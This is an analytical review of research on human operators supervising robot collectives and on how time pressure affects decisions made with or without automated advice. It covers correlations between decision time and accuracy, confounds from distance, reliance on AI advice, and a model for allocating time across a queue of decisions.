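The extra time came before a collective committed to a site, while the operator was building support or attending to another collective. After the commitment, operators took an average of 34 seconds to issue the decide command with the baseline and 39 seconds with the bias-reducing model.

With the original model, operators issued the fewest commands but intervened more than twice as often as with the bias-reducing model. They seem to have left easy decisions to the robots and stepped in when support gathered around the wrong site. On hard decisions, the rate of commands was correlated with success (+0.58) under the original model but not under the bias-reducing model. This doesn't prove that more commands caused more success, but it fits how the robots did alone. Without an operator's input, the original model was almost always wrong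 on hard decisions, while the bias-reducing model was right about two times in three.

Some interventions may have done harm. Roundtree and colleagues report that when operators abandoned a site, it was the highest-valued one 44 per cent of the time with the bias-reducing model and 21 per cent of the time with the baseline. They suggest that operators may have been overloaded. Some operators may instead have abandoned a good site on purpose, to keep two collectives from choosing it. The number of interventions is also uncertain. Roundtree and colleagues report only 0.09 abandon commands per decision with the bias-reducing model, or about one per operator over twelve decisions, which is too few to account for 2.21 interventions. They could not match interventions to particular decisions, so the two counts may cover different periods.

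Operators found the baseline the least demanding, even though it required twice as many commands. Cody and colleagues suggest that the other two models put operators under pressure because a collective might decide before they could influence it. Practice may also have made the last trial feel easier.

Operators predicted what would happen next most accurately with the bias-reducing model, even though their workload was lower with the baseline. Cody and colleagues think that operators may have been too busy issuing commands with the baseline, and that the original model may have changed too quickly for them to follow.

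### How much a wrong choice cost

With the bias-reducing model, selection success was 13 percentage points lower on hard decisions than on easy ones. But *Human collective visualization transparency* reports almost the same average value for the chosen sites, 92.1 on easy decisions and 92.0 on hard ones.

These averages don't directly measure the value lost through mistakes, because the value of the best available site varied. After the best site in an area has gone, the next correct choice may be worth much less. In the baseline results, operators chose the best site less often on hard decisions than on easy ones, but the average value was higher on the hard ones (92.9 compared with 91.7). Measuring the loss would require comparing each chosen site with the best one available at the time.

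The published figures give an upper limit on the loss. With the bias-reducing model, the worst site chosen in a hard decision was worth 78. Since no site was worth more than 100, a wrong choice lost at most 22 points. Wrong choices made up 18.6 per cent of hard decisions, so the average loss per hard decision was at most about 4 points. For easy decisions, where the worst site chosen was worth 68, the average loss was at most about 2 points. If a wrong choice was typically worth 10 points less than the best site, the average losses were about 2 points on hard decisions and half a point on easy ones.

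Roundtree and colleagues left the original model out of their analysis of site values. Without an operator, that model's robots tended to settle on poor sites nearby, so its 63 wrong choices on hard decisions may have been worse, on average, than the bias-reducing model's 29.

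## Were the faster decisions worse on hard cases and on easy ones?

Faster decisions were wrong more often than slower ones when the decision was hard, but right more often when it was easy. Both patterns appear among decisions that operators made with the same model and display, so they can't be due to one model being slower and more accurate than another. But nobody controlled how long each decision took, so the patterns don't show that operators lost accuracy by hurrying. Much of the difference may come from where the best site was.

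### The correlations

Cody et al. and Roundtree et al. both calculated rank correlations between decision time and selection success. The table gives their results for decisions with an operator. To make the correlations easier to compare, the last column shows the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision took longer than a randomly chosen wrong one. A figure of 50 per cent would mean that time and success were unrelated.

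| Decisions | Model | Display | Correlation | Correct one took longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Original | Abstract | none reported | |
| Easy | Bias-reducing | Individual-agent | −0.42 | 19% |
| Easy | Bias-reducing | Abstract | −0.18 | 27% |
| Easy | Baseline | Both | none reported | |
| Hard | Original | Abstract | +0.51 | 80% |
| Hard | Bias-reducing | Individual-agent | none reported | |
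| Hard | Bias-reducing | Abstract | +0.18 | 63% |
| Hard | Baseline | Individual-agent | +0.32 | 69% |
| Hard | Baseline | Abstract | +0.25 | 73% |

The last column follows from the published figures. If a share p of the decisions succeeded and the rank correlation is r, then

$$\text{chance that the correct one took longer} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{r}{\sqrt{12\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

The formula also shows why the correlations on easy decisions can understate the relationship between time and success. When nearly every decision is right, time can't correlate strongly with success, because success hardly varies. With the bias-reducing model and the abstract display, 94 per cent of easy decisions were right. Even if every wrong decision had taken longer than every right one, the correlation would have been only −0.40. The reported −0.18 means that the wrong decision was slower in 73 per cent of pairs.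 With the individual-agent display, where there were more mistakes, the correlation was −0.42 and the wrong decision was slower in 81 per cent of pairs. The two displays therefore differ less than the correlations suggest. However, the 73 per cent is based on only ten wrong decisions, and a few unusual ones could have changed it a lot.

The missing correlations are probably weak but not necessarily zero. Both papers seem to list only statistically significant correlations, and with 140 to 200 decisions in a category, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant. All the reported correlations for decisions with an operator are negative on easy decisions and positive on hard ones.

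### The same number read in opposite ways

The 2020 preprint of *Human collective visualization transparency* discusses the +0.18 correlation for hard decisions as if it were negative. Cody and colleagues report the same correlation from the same data and correctly associate longer decision times with greater accuracy.

The preprint makes the same mistake with its other correlations. Its discussion says that longer decision times contributed to higher success on easy decisions with the individual-agent display and, with either display, on all decisions combined. But the correlations are −0.42 for the easy decisions, and −0.27 and −0.11 for all decisions with the individual-agent and abstract displays, which means that slower decisions succeeded less often. The other papers report the same correlations, so the error is in the interpretation.

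Fast decisions on hard cases succeeded less often, so the preprint's two explanations for why they might have succeeded are not needed. It suggests that the best sites may have stood out more because they were away from other objects on the screen, or that impatient operators may have intervened more.

Roundtree and colleagues' later comparison of models and displays repeats the correlations and a version of both suggestions, but leaves out the reversed statement. It also describes taking more time to perform well as a common trade-off, which fits their results for hard decisions but not for easy ones.

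The correlations suggest giving operators extra time for hard decisions and hurrying them through easy ones, although they aren't strong enough evidence to justify that policy. A designer who relied on the preprint's discussion might do the opposite, which the correlations don't justify either.

### The pattern without an operator

With the original model, the pattern remains when the robots decide by themselves, which it should not if it came from operators hurrying. The table shows the correlations in simulations without an operator. The first two rows come from Cody and colleagues, and the last from the preprint of *Human collective visualization transparency*.

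| Model without an operator | Easy | Hard | All decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.37 | +0.44 | −0.54 |
| Bias-reducing, first set of simulations | −0.44 | none reported | −0.57 |
| Bias-reducing, second set of simulations | −0.35 | −0.14 | −0.53 |

With the original model, slower decisions were less successful on easy cases and more successful on hard ones, as they were for operators overall. Impatience can't explain this, because the robots followed the same rules every time.

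With the bias-reducing model, slower decisions were again less successful on easy cases, but on hard cases the correlation was either unreported or slightly negative. Any explanation of the original model's results should also account for this difference between the models.

The sizes of these correlations aren't directly comparable with those for operators, because Cody and colleagues averaged the results of ten simulated runs before calculating the correlations. Averaging removes much of the chance variation and can make a correlation stronger, so the signs are more informative than the exact values.

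### How distance can produce the pattern

Distance could explain the results without assuming that supervisors were hasty or patient. None of the papers tests this explanation, but it follows from the layout of the sites and the definition of decision time.

Decision time includes the flight to the chosen site. The best site is near the collective for its first easy decision and far from it for its first hard one, so wrong decisions tend to take longer than correct ones on easy cases and less time on hard cases.

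The final flight is too short to explain the whole pattern. At 60 kilometres an hour, an extra 200 metres takes 12 seconds. We can estimate the actual difference in time between correct and wrong decisions from the correlation r, the success rate p and the standard deviation of decision times s:

$$\text{average difference} \approx \frac{r\,s}{\sqrt{p\,(1-p)}}$$

For hard decisions with an operator and the original model, s is 92 seconds, and the formula gives a difference of about 95 seconds. This is a rough estimate, because the formula is exact for ordinary correlations and the papers report rank correlations. Even so, the final flight could account for only about an eighth of the difference.

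The flights before the decision probably matter more. A round trip takes 24 seconds longer to a site at 350 metres than to one at 150 metres, and a collective needs many such trips to build support. Suppose two robots support a site at first and each round of trips doubles their number. After five rounds, 64 robots support it, enough for the collective to commit. Ignoring time spent at base, five rounds take 90 seconds for the near site and 210 seconds for the far one. Including the final flight, choosing the far site would take 132 seconds longer. Real support doesn't double so neatly, but repeated trips could easily produce a difference of 95 seconds.

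Robots also take longer to find distant sites. Cody and colleagues fitted a formula to simulated exploration, and it makes a robot at least 2.3 times as likely to discover a site 150 metres away as an equally good one 350 metres away. Many collectives that chose the best site on hard decisions must therefore have spent longer looking for it.

The bias-reducing model provides a partial test of this explanation. Its robots wait at base after short trips, which removes much of the near site's speed advantage. If trip length causes the positive correlation on hard decisions, the correlation should shrink or disappear with this model, and it did when there was no operator.

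The same reasoning works less well for easy decisions. The waiting should also have reduced the extra time robots took to choose a distant site by mistake, but the correlations without an operator were still clearly negative (−0.44 and −0.35), so something besides distance probably contributed.

The slow easy decisions may have been the ones where robots disagreed. When support is split between several sites, the collective takes longer to commit and is more likely to choose the wrong one. Poor options may have had a similar effect. Cody and colleagues note that the robots' selection method delays a decision when all the options are poor, as they could be once other collectives had taken the best sites. If the remaining sites were also close in value, mistakes would be more likely too. In both cases, the decision would be slow because it was difficult, despite counting as easy in the experiment.

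### What operators may have added

When an operator is involved, slow and fast decisions may also differ in how much help the robots received. This could explain much of the correlation between time and accuracy on hard decisions with the original model, because operators made those decisions about a minute slower on average but much more accurate.

If operators left two in five of these decisions to the robots, with the same results as in the simulations, the overall averages with an operator mean that the other three in five would have taken 4.9 minutes on average and been right 89 per cent of the time. The slow decisions would have been much more successful because operators had redirected the robots. An operator who waited without sending any commands would have gained almost nothing.

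The operators' commands support this interpretation. On hard decisions with the original model, Cody and colleagues found that success correlated at +0.62 with investigate commands per minute and at +0.36 with decide commands per minute. Successful decisions also tended to take longer, so they must have involved considerably more commands in total.

With the bias-reducing model, mixing helped and unhelped decisions should have the opposite effect. Operators made this model both faster and more accurate, so the decisions they left to the robots should have been slower and less successful. This may partly explain the negative correlation on easy decisions. It can't explain the +0.18 correlation on hard ones, so that result seems to be better evidence that taking longer helped.

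But distance could also account for this result. A correlation of +0.18 corresponds to a difference of only about 33 seconds between correct and wrong decisions. One extra-long round trip and the longer final flight add up to 36 seconds. Robots sent to support a distant site have to make at least some of these trips, however quickly the operator recognized the site as the best.

Waiting most plausibly helped operators with the baseline model, whose robots can't settle on a site by themselves in the meantime. On hard decisions, correct choices took roughly 95 seconds longer than wrong ones with the individual-agent display and 105 seconds longer with the abstract display. In these decisions the best site was far away and probably appeared on the map later than the others, and an operator who chose before it appeared could not have chosen correctly. On easy decisions the best site was likely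 to appear early, so waiting would have gained little, and neither paper reports a correlation.

This would be a real speed–accuracy trade-off, but the published results don't establish it. Operators can send commands only to robots at base, and robots that support a distant site spend more time away from it. Building support for the best site may therefore have taken longer even for operators who had seen the site early.

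The baseline's command rates don't provide separate evidence either. Cody and colleagues report a correlation of −0.21 between success on hard decisions and the number of decide commands per minute. Operators issued about one decide command per decision with this model, so the rate is roughly one divided by the decision time. The −0.21 therefore mostly reflects the same relationship as the +0.25 correlation between success and time.

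With the individual-agent display, the number of investigate commands showed the same reversal between easy and hard decisions that decision time showed elsewhere. Roundtree and colleagues report that operators using the baseline model succeeded less often on easy decisions when they issued more of these commands (−0.16), but more often on hard decisions (+0.24). A long series of commands may indicate that something has already gone wrong on an easy decision, while on a hard one the operator may need it to win support for a distant site. Long decision times could have the same two explanations.

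### Why the overall correlations mislead

Combining easy and hard decisions can hide how time relates to success within each group. With the original model and an operator, the correlation between decision time and success was +0.51 on hard decisions but −0.19 on all decisions together. Someone who saw only the overall figure would conclude that slower decisions were worse, although on hard decisions they were more successful.

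The overall correlation between decision time and success is negative because hard decisions were both slower and less successful than easy ones, so most of the slow decisions in the combined data are hard ones. Even if time made no difference within either group, the gap between the groups would produce an overall correlation of about −0.3. The positive relationship among hard decisions brings the correlation closer to zero but doesn't make it positive. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

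The overall correlation can still be useful for prediction. If an operator has already spent five minutes on a decision with the original model, the decision is probably hard, and a second opinion may be worthwhile. But this doesn't mean the operator should have decided sooner.

Without an operator, the original model has an overall correlation of −0.54. This is stronger than the −0.37 on easy decisions, even though the correlation on hard decisions is +0.44. Most of the overall correlation must therefore come from the difference between easy and hard decisions.

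### How certain the correlations are

Several of the correlations are weak, even if we accept the published statistics. The correlation of +0.18 on hard decisions has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.33. The correlation of +0.51 with the original model is much more secure, with an interval of about 0.38 to 0.62.

Like the significance tests, these intervals treat each operator's decisions as independent, but some operators may have been consistently faster or more accurate than others. If such differences accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in both time and success, the 156 hard decisions used to calculate the +0.18 correlation would provide about as much information as 110 independent ones. That correlation would then no longer be statistically significant, but the +0.51 correlation would remain so.

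Differences between operators could even give the correlation between decision time and accuracy the wrong sign. Suppose skilled operators take three minutes and are right 95 per cent of the time, while less skilled operators take five minutes and are right 75 per cent of the time. Slower decisions will be less accurate in the combined data, even if every operator would do better by taking longer. To find out whether time helps, researchers need to compare slow and fast decisions by the same person.

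### How to separate haste from distance

Researchers could better analyze the existing recordings by timing each decision from when the best site first appears on the operator's map to when the collective commits to a site. This would exclude the search for the best site and the final flight. Researchers could then compare decisions by the same operator, accounting for how far away the chosen site was and whether the operator was busy with another collective.

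This analysis would still not fully separate the two explanations. On a collective's first hard decision, the correct site is far away and the wrong ones are usually nearer, so few correct and wrong choices can be compared at the same distance. Later decisions vary more, but they depend on earlier ones, so operators who chose differently at first may face different problems later.

A new experiment could avoid this by placing every site 250 metres from base. Flights would then take the same time whichever site a collective chose, so trip length could not explain a difference in time between correct and wrong decisions. Experimenters could vary the difficulty of decisions by changing how close the sites were in value, as in most laboratory studies of choice.

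The experiment would also need to control how much time operators had. Each operator could face several deadlines for sending commands, such as two, three and four minutes, in random order. The baseline model would suit this best, because its robots can't choose a site before the operator does. If success fell under the shorter deadlines even when the best site was already on the map, operators would be losing accuracy by deciding faster. If it fell only when the best site had not yet appeared, the cause would be that the robots had too little time to find it.

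Repeating the experiment with near and far sites would show the added effect of distance. Researchers could also run the same maps without an operator, using both the original and bias-reducing models, to measure what the robots would have done anyway.

Such an experiment would need more decisions than existing experiments provide. Researchers would need about 280 independent decisions under each deadline to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in success from 81 to 71 per cent. The original experiment had 156 hard decisions with the bias-reducing model, and they were not independent.

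## What happens when operators are made to hurry?

People who have to hurry usually make more mistakes, although good automated advice can hide much of the loss in accuracy and bad advice can add to it. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers set the time limits, which nobody did in the work with robot collectives. This lets the experiments show what haste causes, but most are less like real supervision because one person makes one decision at a time. Few varied both the time limit and the difficulty of the decision, and those few do not show that haste always does more harm when decisions are hard.

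### Puzzles with and without a timer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines. One was thirsty, vomiting and bloated, with a migraine and brain fog. Under its rules, brain fog led to low blood pressure, and low blood pressure together with migraine, thirst and bloating called for tranquilizers. Tranquilizers were the best choice because they accounted for four of the five symptoms. Vitamins were also acceptable but accounted for only three. The best medicine scored one point, an acceptable but inferior one half a point, and any other nothing.

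About half the questions were easy and the rest were hard, and the two kinds looked alike on the screen. In a hard question, the best medicine accounted for relatively few symptoms, so participants had to check several other medicines to be sure it was the best.

Some participants worked alone. Others saw an AI recommendation with a short explanation, either before they answered or after giving a first answer, which they could change. A mixed group got one of these three arrangements at random on each question. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an inferior one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. Anyone who always followed it would have scored about 70 out of 100.

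In the main experiment, 316 people recruited online had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could. Roughly half saw two timers, one for the whole session and one that allowed 60 seconds for each alien. The per-alien timer turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, but participants could keep working after that. If the advice came after a first answer, this timer allowed another 20 seconds. The table gives the average score out of 100, the average time per question, and how often participants gave the AI's answer when it was inferior or wrong.

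| AI advice | Score: no timers | Score: timers | Seconds: no timers | Seconds: timers | Followed poor advice: no timers | Followed poor advice: timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 51 | 86 | 44 | | |
| Before answering | 77 | 74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| After a first answer | 79 | 76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixed | 73 | 73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

People who worked alone took about half as long with the timers, and their average score fell by 15 points. Only about 40 people worked without the AI, so the true fall could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points. Participants who saw the advice first sped up almost as much but lost only 3 points, which could easily be chance. The AI may have protected them from the effects of hurrying, but the 12-point difference between the two groups is also uncertain and could be anywhere from about −2 to 26 points.

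People earned more points per minute when timers hurried them. Those who worked alone earned about 0.46 points a minute without timers and 0.70 with them. When the advice came first, the rate rose from 0.61 to 1.08. Like the reward rate in the drift-diffusion model, this measure treats a wrong prescription as no worse than a missed success.

The timers also made people who saw the advice first 18 percentage points more likely to follow it when it was poor. Since the AI gave poor advice on 40 per cent of questions, they followed poor advice on about 7 more questions in every 100. If they would otherwise have found the best medicine each time, this would have lowered their average score by about 5 points. The actual fall was smaller, probably because they would have got some of those questions wrong anyway and because they also followed more of the good advice. With a less accurate AI, the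 same change in behaviour would have lowered scores more.

Asking participants for an answer before showing them the advice reduced this problem. Under time pressure, those who answered first followed poor advice 44 per cent of the time, but they took 14 seconds longer per question than those who saw the advice first, and their scores were not significantly higher. Without timers, the order made no significant difference to score, time or reliance.

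Participants in the mixed group saw advice before answering only some of the questions. Without timers, they were also more likely to accept poor advice shown first than people who saw it first on every question. With timers, Swaroop and colleagues found no such difference, perhaps because hurried people were already relying heavily on the AI.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers shows how easily a study can fail to detect the harm done by hurrying. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute sessions with and without timers. Those who worked alone took 41 seconds with timers and 63 without, yet scored almost the same, 59 and 58. However, participants who had worked with timers kept working quickly after the timers were removed, so the two conditions were no longer very different. Randomizing the order of the conditions does not solve this problem. If operators react the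 same way, a busy hour could also affect how carefully they work in the quiet hour that follows.

### Deciding on less evidence and working harder

Accuracy scores and response times alone can't show how people went faster. People may have required less evidence before answering, or worked harder to take it in. Researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities with evidence-accumulation models that total the evidence for each answer separately.

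*Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild* (Boag, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reviews several such studies of simulated ship surveillance and air-traffic control. In the ship task, participants watched a drone's view of five shipping lanes, partly hidden by cloud, and classified passing ships by the equipment on deck. In the air-traffic task, they judged whether two aircraft would come too close to each other. Decisions in the reviewed studies took about 2 to 10 seconds on average, longer than most laboratory choices but much shorter than a decision with a robot collective.

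The most consistent response to time pressure was to lower the threshold, which means requiring less evidence before deciding. Every study in the review that increased time pressure found this, whether the researchers shortened the deadline, showed more items in the same time or told participants to favour speed.

People also worked harder, but this only partly made up for the lost time. With shorter deadlines in the ship task, evidence built up faster for both right and wrong answers, and the gap between the two rates narrowed. For example, evidence might normally grow by 6 units a second for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one. If time pressure raises those rates to 7 and 5, both answers reach the threshold sooner, but the right answer's advantage shrinks from 3 units a second to 2. Random variation will then cause the wrong answer to reach the threshold first more often.

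Some of the extra effort came from people's spare capacity. In one experiment, participants classified ships while also responding to an unrelated signal. When the deadlines became shorter, they classified the ships faster but responded to the signal more slowly. Operators who supervise several vehicles often fail to notice that one needs them, and they may be even less likely to notice while hurrying through another decision.

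An experiment with simulated drones supports the same conclusion. In *Effect of Time Pressure and Target Uncertainty on Human Operator Performance* (Liu, Peterson and colleagues, 2016), participants identified images as their main task and responded to other events during the mission as secondary tasks. Time pressure affected performance on the secondary tasks and raised participants' reported workload. A study that measured only accuracy on the main task could have missed much of this effect.

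Different kinds of pressure can have different effects. Palada, Neal and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the causes of adapting, and failing to adapt, to time pressure*, ran two studies in which people classified several items at once. More items made participants less cautious. Shorter deadlines mainly caused a failure of encoding, in which people took in too little of what they saw before they began to weigh it, and extra effort only partly compensated. An operator working from such incomplete evidence may make a mistake even with a high threshold.

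Hurried people may also prefer one kind of mistake to another. Boag and colleagues describe how people under time pressure became more willing to report that two aircraft were in conflict. This produces more false alarms but fewer missed conflicts, which is sensible when a missed conflict could lead to a collision. An overall accuracy figure would count both mistakes equally.

These accounts depend on models because a person's threshold can't be observed directly. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) measured more directly how much of an image people looked at. They had 45 novices search X-ray images of bags for guns and knives. After a glimpse of the whole bag, participants could see only a small part of the image at a time and used the mouse to move the visible area. One group had 5 seconds for each bag and the other had 10.

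The group with 5 seconds answered faster and detected threats less well. When a bag contained no threat, they also uncovered less of the image before answering, so they were deciding on less evidence, whether or not their thresholds changed. The experiment may understate how much haste harms performance, because Rieger and colleagues excluded three people, all in the 5-second group, who had stopped responding or searching.

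Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues (2026), in *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, introduced a task that measures how much evidence a person has gathered before each decision under time pressure. A similar measure in a supervision task would help distinguish an operator who stopped looking too soon from one who looked long enough but took in too little.

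### Leaning on the automation

An operator with an automated aid can also save time by accepting its advice without checking it. This helps only if the aid is better than the operator.

*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) varied how much time people had to find targets in a simulated drone task and how reliable their automated aid was. People depended on the aid more under time pressure, which improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

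Time pressure can improve performance by making operators less likely to overrule a highly reliable aid. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) explains this with an earlier experiment by Rice and Keller. People with plenty of time often overruled the aid and did worse than it would have done alone. People in a hurry tended to follow it, and did as well as the aid or better.

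Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find, and found that this benefit was larger for hard targets than for easy ones. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an operator follows the aid without checking in a share f of decisions and decides alone in the rest. If the aid is right with probability r and the operator with probability h, then

$$\text{accuracy} = f\,r + (1-f)\,h$$

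Suppose that haste raises f from 40 to 80 per cent and lowers the operator's own accuracy from 95 to 90 per cent on easy decisions and from 65 to 55 per cent on hard ones. The table uses these invented figures with a good aid and a poor one, each assumed to be as reliable on hard decisions as on easy ones.

| Aid | Decision | Accuracy with time | Accuracy in a hurry | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
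| Right 95% of the time | Easy | 95% | 94% | −1 |
| Right 95% of the time | Hard | 77% | 87% | +10 |
| Right 60% of the time | Easy | 81% | 66% | −15 |
| Right 60% of the time | Hard | 63% | 59% | −4 |

With the good aid, haste improves accuracy on hard decisions, where the operator most needs help. With the poor aid, haste does the most damage on easy decisions, because the operator gives up a reliable judgment for an unreliable one. This happens even though haste harms the operator's own judgment more on hard decisions. In practice, the aid may also be less accurate on hard decisions. If it is right 95 per cent of the time on easy decisions and 60 per cent on hard ones, haste lowers accuracy more on hard decisions (by 4 points) than on easy ones (by 1 point).

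Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* that people used automation more under time pressure, with no clear change in the quality of their plans. Sixteen people, most of them students, had five minutes to match missiles to missions. They could do this by hand or ask software for a plan that met the basic requirements but usually wasn't the best possible. In one of two scenarios, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to change the plan.

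Operators had twice the odds of asking for the software's help more often in the hurried scenario. Overall performance did not differ significantly, but with only 16 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss. The new orders also created extra work, so the effect may not have come from the shorter time alone.

Several participants, however, said afterwards that they should have used the software once the priorities changed, but had been under too much pressure to think of it. The person with the best result in the hurried scenario used it, then improved the plan by changing one pair of missiles. Operators may need practice with an aid before it becomes useful in an emergency.

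The stage at which people have to hurry also matters. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao, Gomez and Huang in which people made an initial decision, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. Having less time for the initial decision did not consistently make people rely on the advice more, but having less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less, perhaps because keeping their answer was quicker than evaluating another. Time pressure may therefore push people toward whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own.

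### When the advice is wrong

A hurried operator has less chance to catch the automation's mistakes. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to choose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission by accepting or rejecting automated advice. With 12 seconds, participants judged less accurately when to accept the advice and reported a higher workload. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) report in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* that these participants also detected fewer of the automation's errors. Showing people more about how the automation reached its advice helped, but did not remove the effect of the shorter limit.

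Salatino and colleagues also describe a 2022 luggage-screening experiment in which Rieger and Manzey gave participants 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each image. Time pressure worsened performance both with and without automated advice, and participants agreed with many of the incorrect recommendations.

Wrong advice can also cause mistakes among operators who don't accept it blindly. In an air-traffic experiment that Boag and colleagues review, automated advice slowed the build-up of evidence for the opposite answer. Participants still had to process information about the aircraft before they responded, but they took longer to disagree with the automation than to make the same judgment unaided. This seems a reasonable way to use a good aid when there is plenty of time. Near a deadline, though, an operator who would have rejected bad advice may run out of time first.

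When an operator runs out of time, the outcome depends on the system's default action. In the 2021 luggage-screening experiment, the researchers counted a missing answer as "no threat", so running out of time on a bag with a gun in it counted as missing the gun. If a system carries out its own recommendation when the operator doesn't respond, disagreeing too late has the same effect as agreeing. Someone reading the records may then conclude that the operator trusted the automation too much, when the problem was that rejecting its advice took too long.

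In *Effects of System Reliability and Time Pressure on Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (Liu, Ghatas and colleagues, 2017), twenty-four students checked software that marked targets in images from drones. The software was right 40 or 80 per cent of the time, and the students had 5 or 10 seconds to correct its marks. If they did nothing, the system accepted the marks.

Overall, the students were more accurate with the shorter limit. The improvement appeared with the more reliable software, where accuracy was 85.5 per cent with 5 seconds and 77.8 per cent with 10. With the less reliable software, accuracy was 84.9 per cent with 5 seconds and 86.0 per cent with 10. Liu, Ghatas and colleagues suggest that 10 seconds may have been so long that people lost interest.

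Automatic acceptance may have contributed, but it probably can't explain the whole gain, because accepting everything from the more reliable software would have been right only about 80 per cent of the time. The shorter limit may have put little pressure on most participants, since answers took 2.4 to 2.8 seconds on average in every condition. Each participant saw only about ten images per condition, so the result is weak evidence that haste improves accuracy.

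Salatino and colleagues found no effect of time pressure on decisions, although the choices were more serious. Thirty-six military cadets and officers acted as drone operators and had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack in each scenario. In half of the test, an AI advised them. Some scenarios clearly justified an attack, some clearly ruled it out, and others posed a moral dilemma, such as a chance to protect allied troops at the risk of harming civilians.

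Participants attacked in 96 per cent of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 2 per cent of those that ruled it out and 60 per cent of the dilemmas. Neither the time limit nor the AI had a significant effect on these rates. In the clear cases, people were almost always right, which left little room to detect an effect of haste. In the dilemmas, no answer counted as correct, and participants could have attacked different targets without changing the overall rate. The finding therefore provides little evidence about whether haste made the decisions worse.

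Time pressure slightly reduced how responsible participants felt for their decisions. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average rating fell from 73.3 when they had 15 seconds to 70.8 when they had 4. Advice from the AI lowered the average more, from 75.2 to 69.1. Feeling less responsible might make an operator less inclined to question the advice, but the experiment did not show this.

### Does haste cost more on hard decisions?

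The experiments do not support a general rule that hurrying reduces accuracy more on hard decisions than on easy ones. Even for operators who rely on their own judgment, the drift-diffusion model predicts this pattern only under moderate time limits, and automated advice can change it.

Tunstall and Rice provide the clearest comparison because they varied both time pressure and difficulty. In their experiment, following a reliable aid under time pressure helped more on hard decisions than on easy ones. This is the opposite of what a simple rule would predict, but it applies only to people with a reliable aid. Liu, Peterson and colleagues also varied both, and found that the effect of time pressure on the main task depended on how uncertain the target was. This interaction alone does not show that performance fell more on the more uncertain images.

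Boag and colleagues conclude that complex or unclear images are especially likely to cause errors when people are near the limit of what they can handle. This is plausible, but some of the research behind it varied difficulty and deadlines separately. Palada and colleagues, for example, changed the complexity of the items in their first study and the deadline in their second. Such studies can show that each factor reduces performance, but not that the two together reduce it by more than the sum of their separate effects.

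Swaroop and colleagues varied both difficulty and time pressure, but they compared easy and hard questions only among people in the mixed group who had timers. They split these people in half by how often they followed poor advice. On hard questions, the half who followed it more often scored 55 when they saw the advice first and 70 when they answered first. On easy questions, they scored about the same either way and were faster with the advice first. The other half scored about the same on hard questions either way, and were also faster with the advice first.

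Hurried people who rely heavily on an AI may therefore do better on hard questions if they have to answer first. But the comparison doesn't show whether time pressure does more harm on hard questions, because everyone in it was timed. Some of the 15-point gap may also come from how the researchers formed the groups, since they chose people who had often accepted poor advice.

The results could also differ for experienced operators, since many of these experiments tested students and people recruited online. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) notes that experts often develop shortcuts that work well under pressure, so the effect of a deadline depends on who faces it. A case that is hard for a student may be routine for an experienced operator. The shortcuts may help much less with a case unlike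 any the expert has seen.

The answer also depends on how researchers measure the loss of accuracy. Suppose haste lowers accuracy from 98 to 94 per cent on easy decisions and from 75 to 65 per cent on hard ones. Accuracy falls by more percentage points on the hard decisions, but the error rate triples on the easy ones and rises by only two-fifths on the hard ones. In a shift with 90 easy decisions and 10 hard ones, haste would add an average of 3.6 mistakes on the easy decisions and 1 on the hard ones, so most of the extra mistakes would occur in cases that seemed too simple to need more time.

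## How should an operator divide time among waiting decisions?

An operator with a queue of decisions can hurry through all of them, or skip some and spend longer on the rest. Srivastava and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to show that skipping is sometimes better. How much it helps depends on how accuracy rises with time spent on a decision and on what happens to the skipped decisions.

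### Why skipping can beat hurrying

In the model, an operator has T seconds for N decisions, all equally hard and equally important. The chance of getting a decision right after t seconds, f(t), follows an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off.

Suppose two decisions have each had so little time that their accuracy is still rising faster and faster. Moving a second from one to the other increases the expected number of correct answers, because one decision gains more than the other loses. The operator should keep moving time until one decision has none. Once accuracy is levelling off, a second does more good for whichever decision has had less time, so the two should get equal shares. The best plan is therefore to give equal time to some number of decisions, m, and none to the rest. The operator chooses m to maximise the expected number of correct answers:

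$$m \cdot f(T/m)$$

Srivastava and colleagues give an example with ten decisions, 30 seconds and the curve

$$f(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-5)}}$$

which reaches 50 per cent accuracy after five seconds. The table shows what happens as the operator handles more of the ten. The last column adds a default action that is right 70 per cent of the time whenever the operator skips a decision.

| Decisions handled | Seconds for each | Accuracy | Correct, if skipping counts as failure | Correct, with the default |
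|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0 | 7.00 |
| 3 | 10 | 99.3% | 2.98 | 7.88 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 92.4% | 3.70 | 7.90 |
| 5 | 6 | 73.1% | 3.66 | 7.16 |
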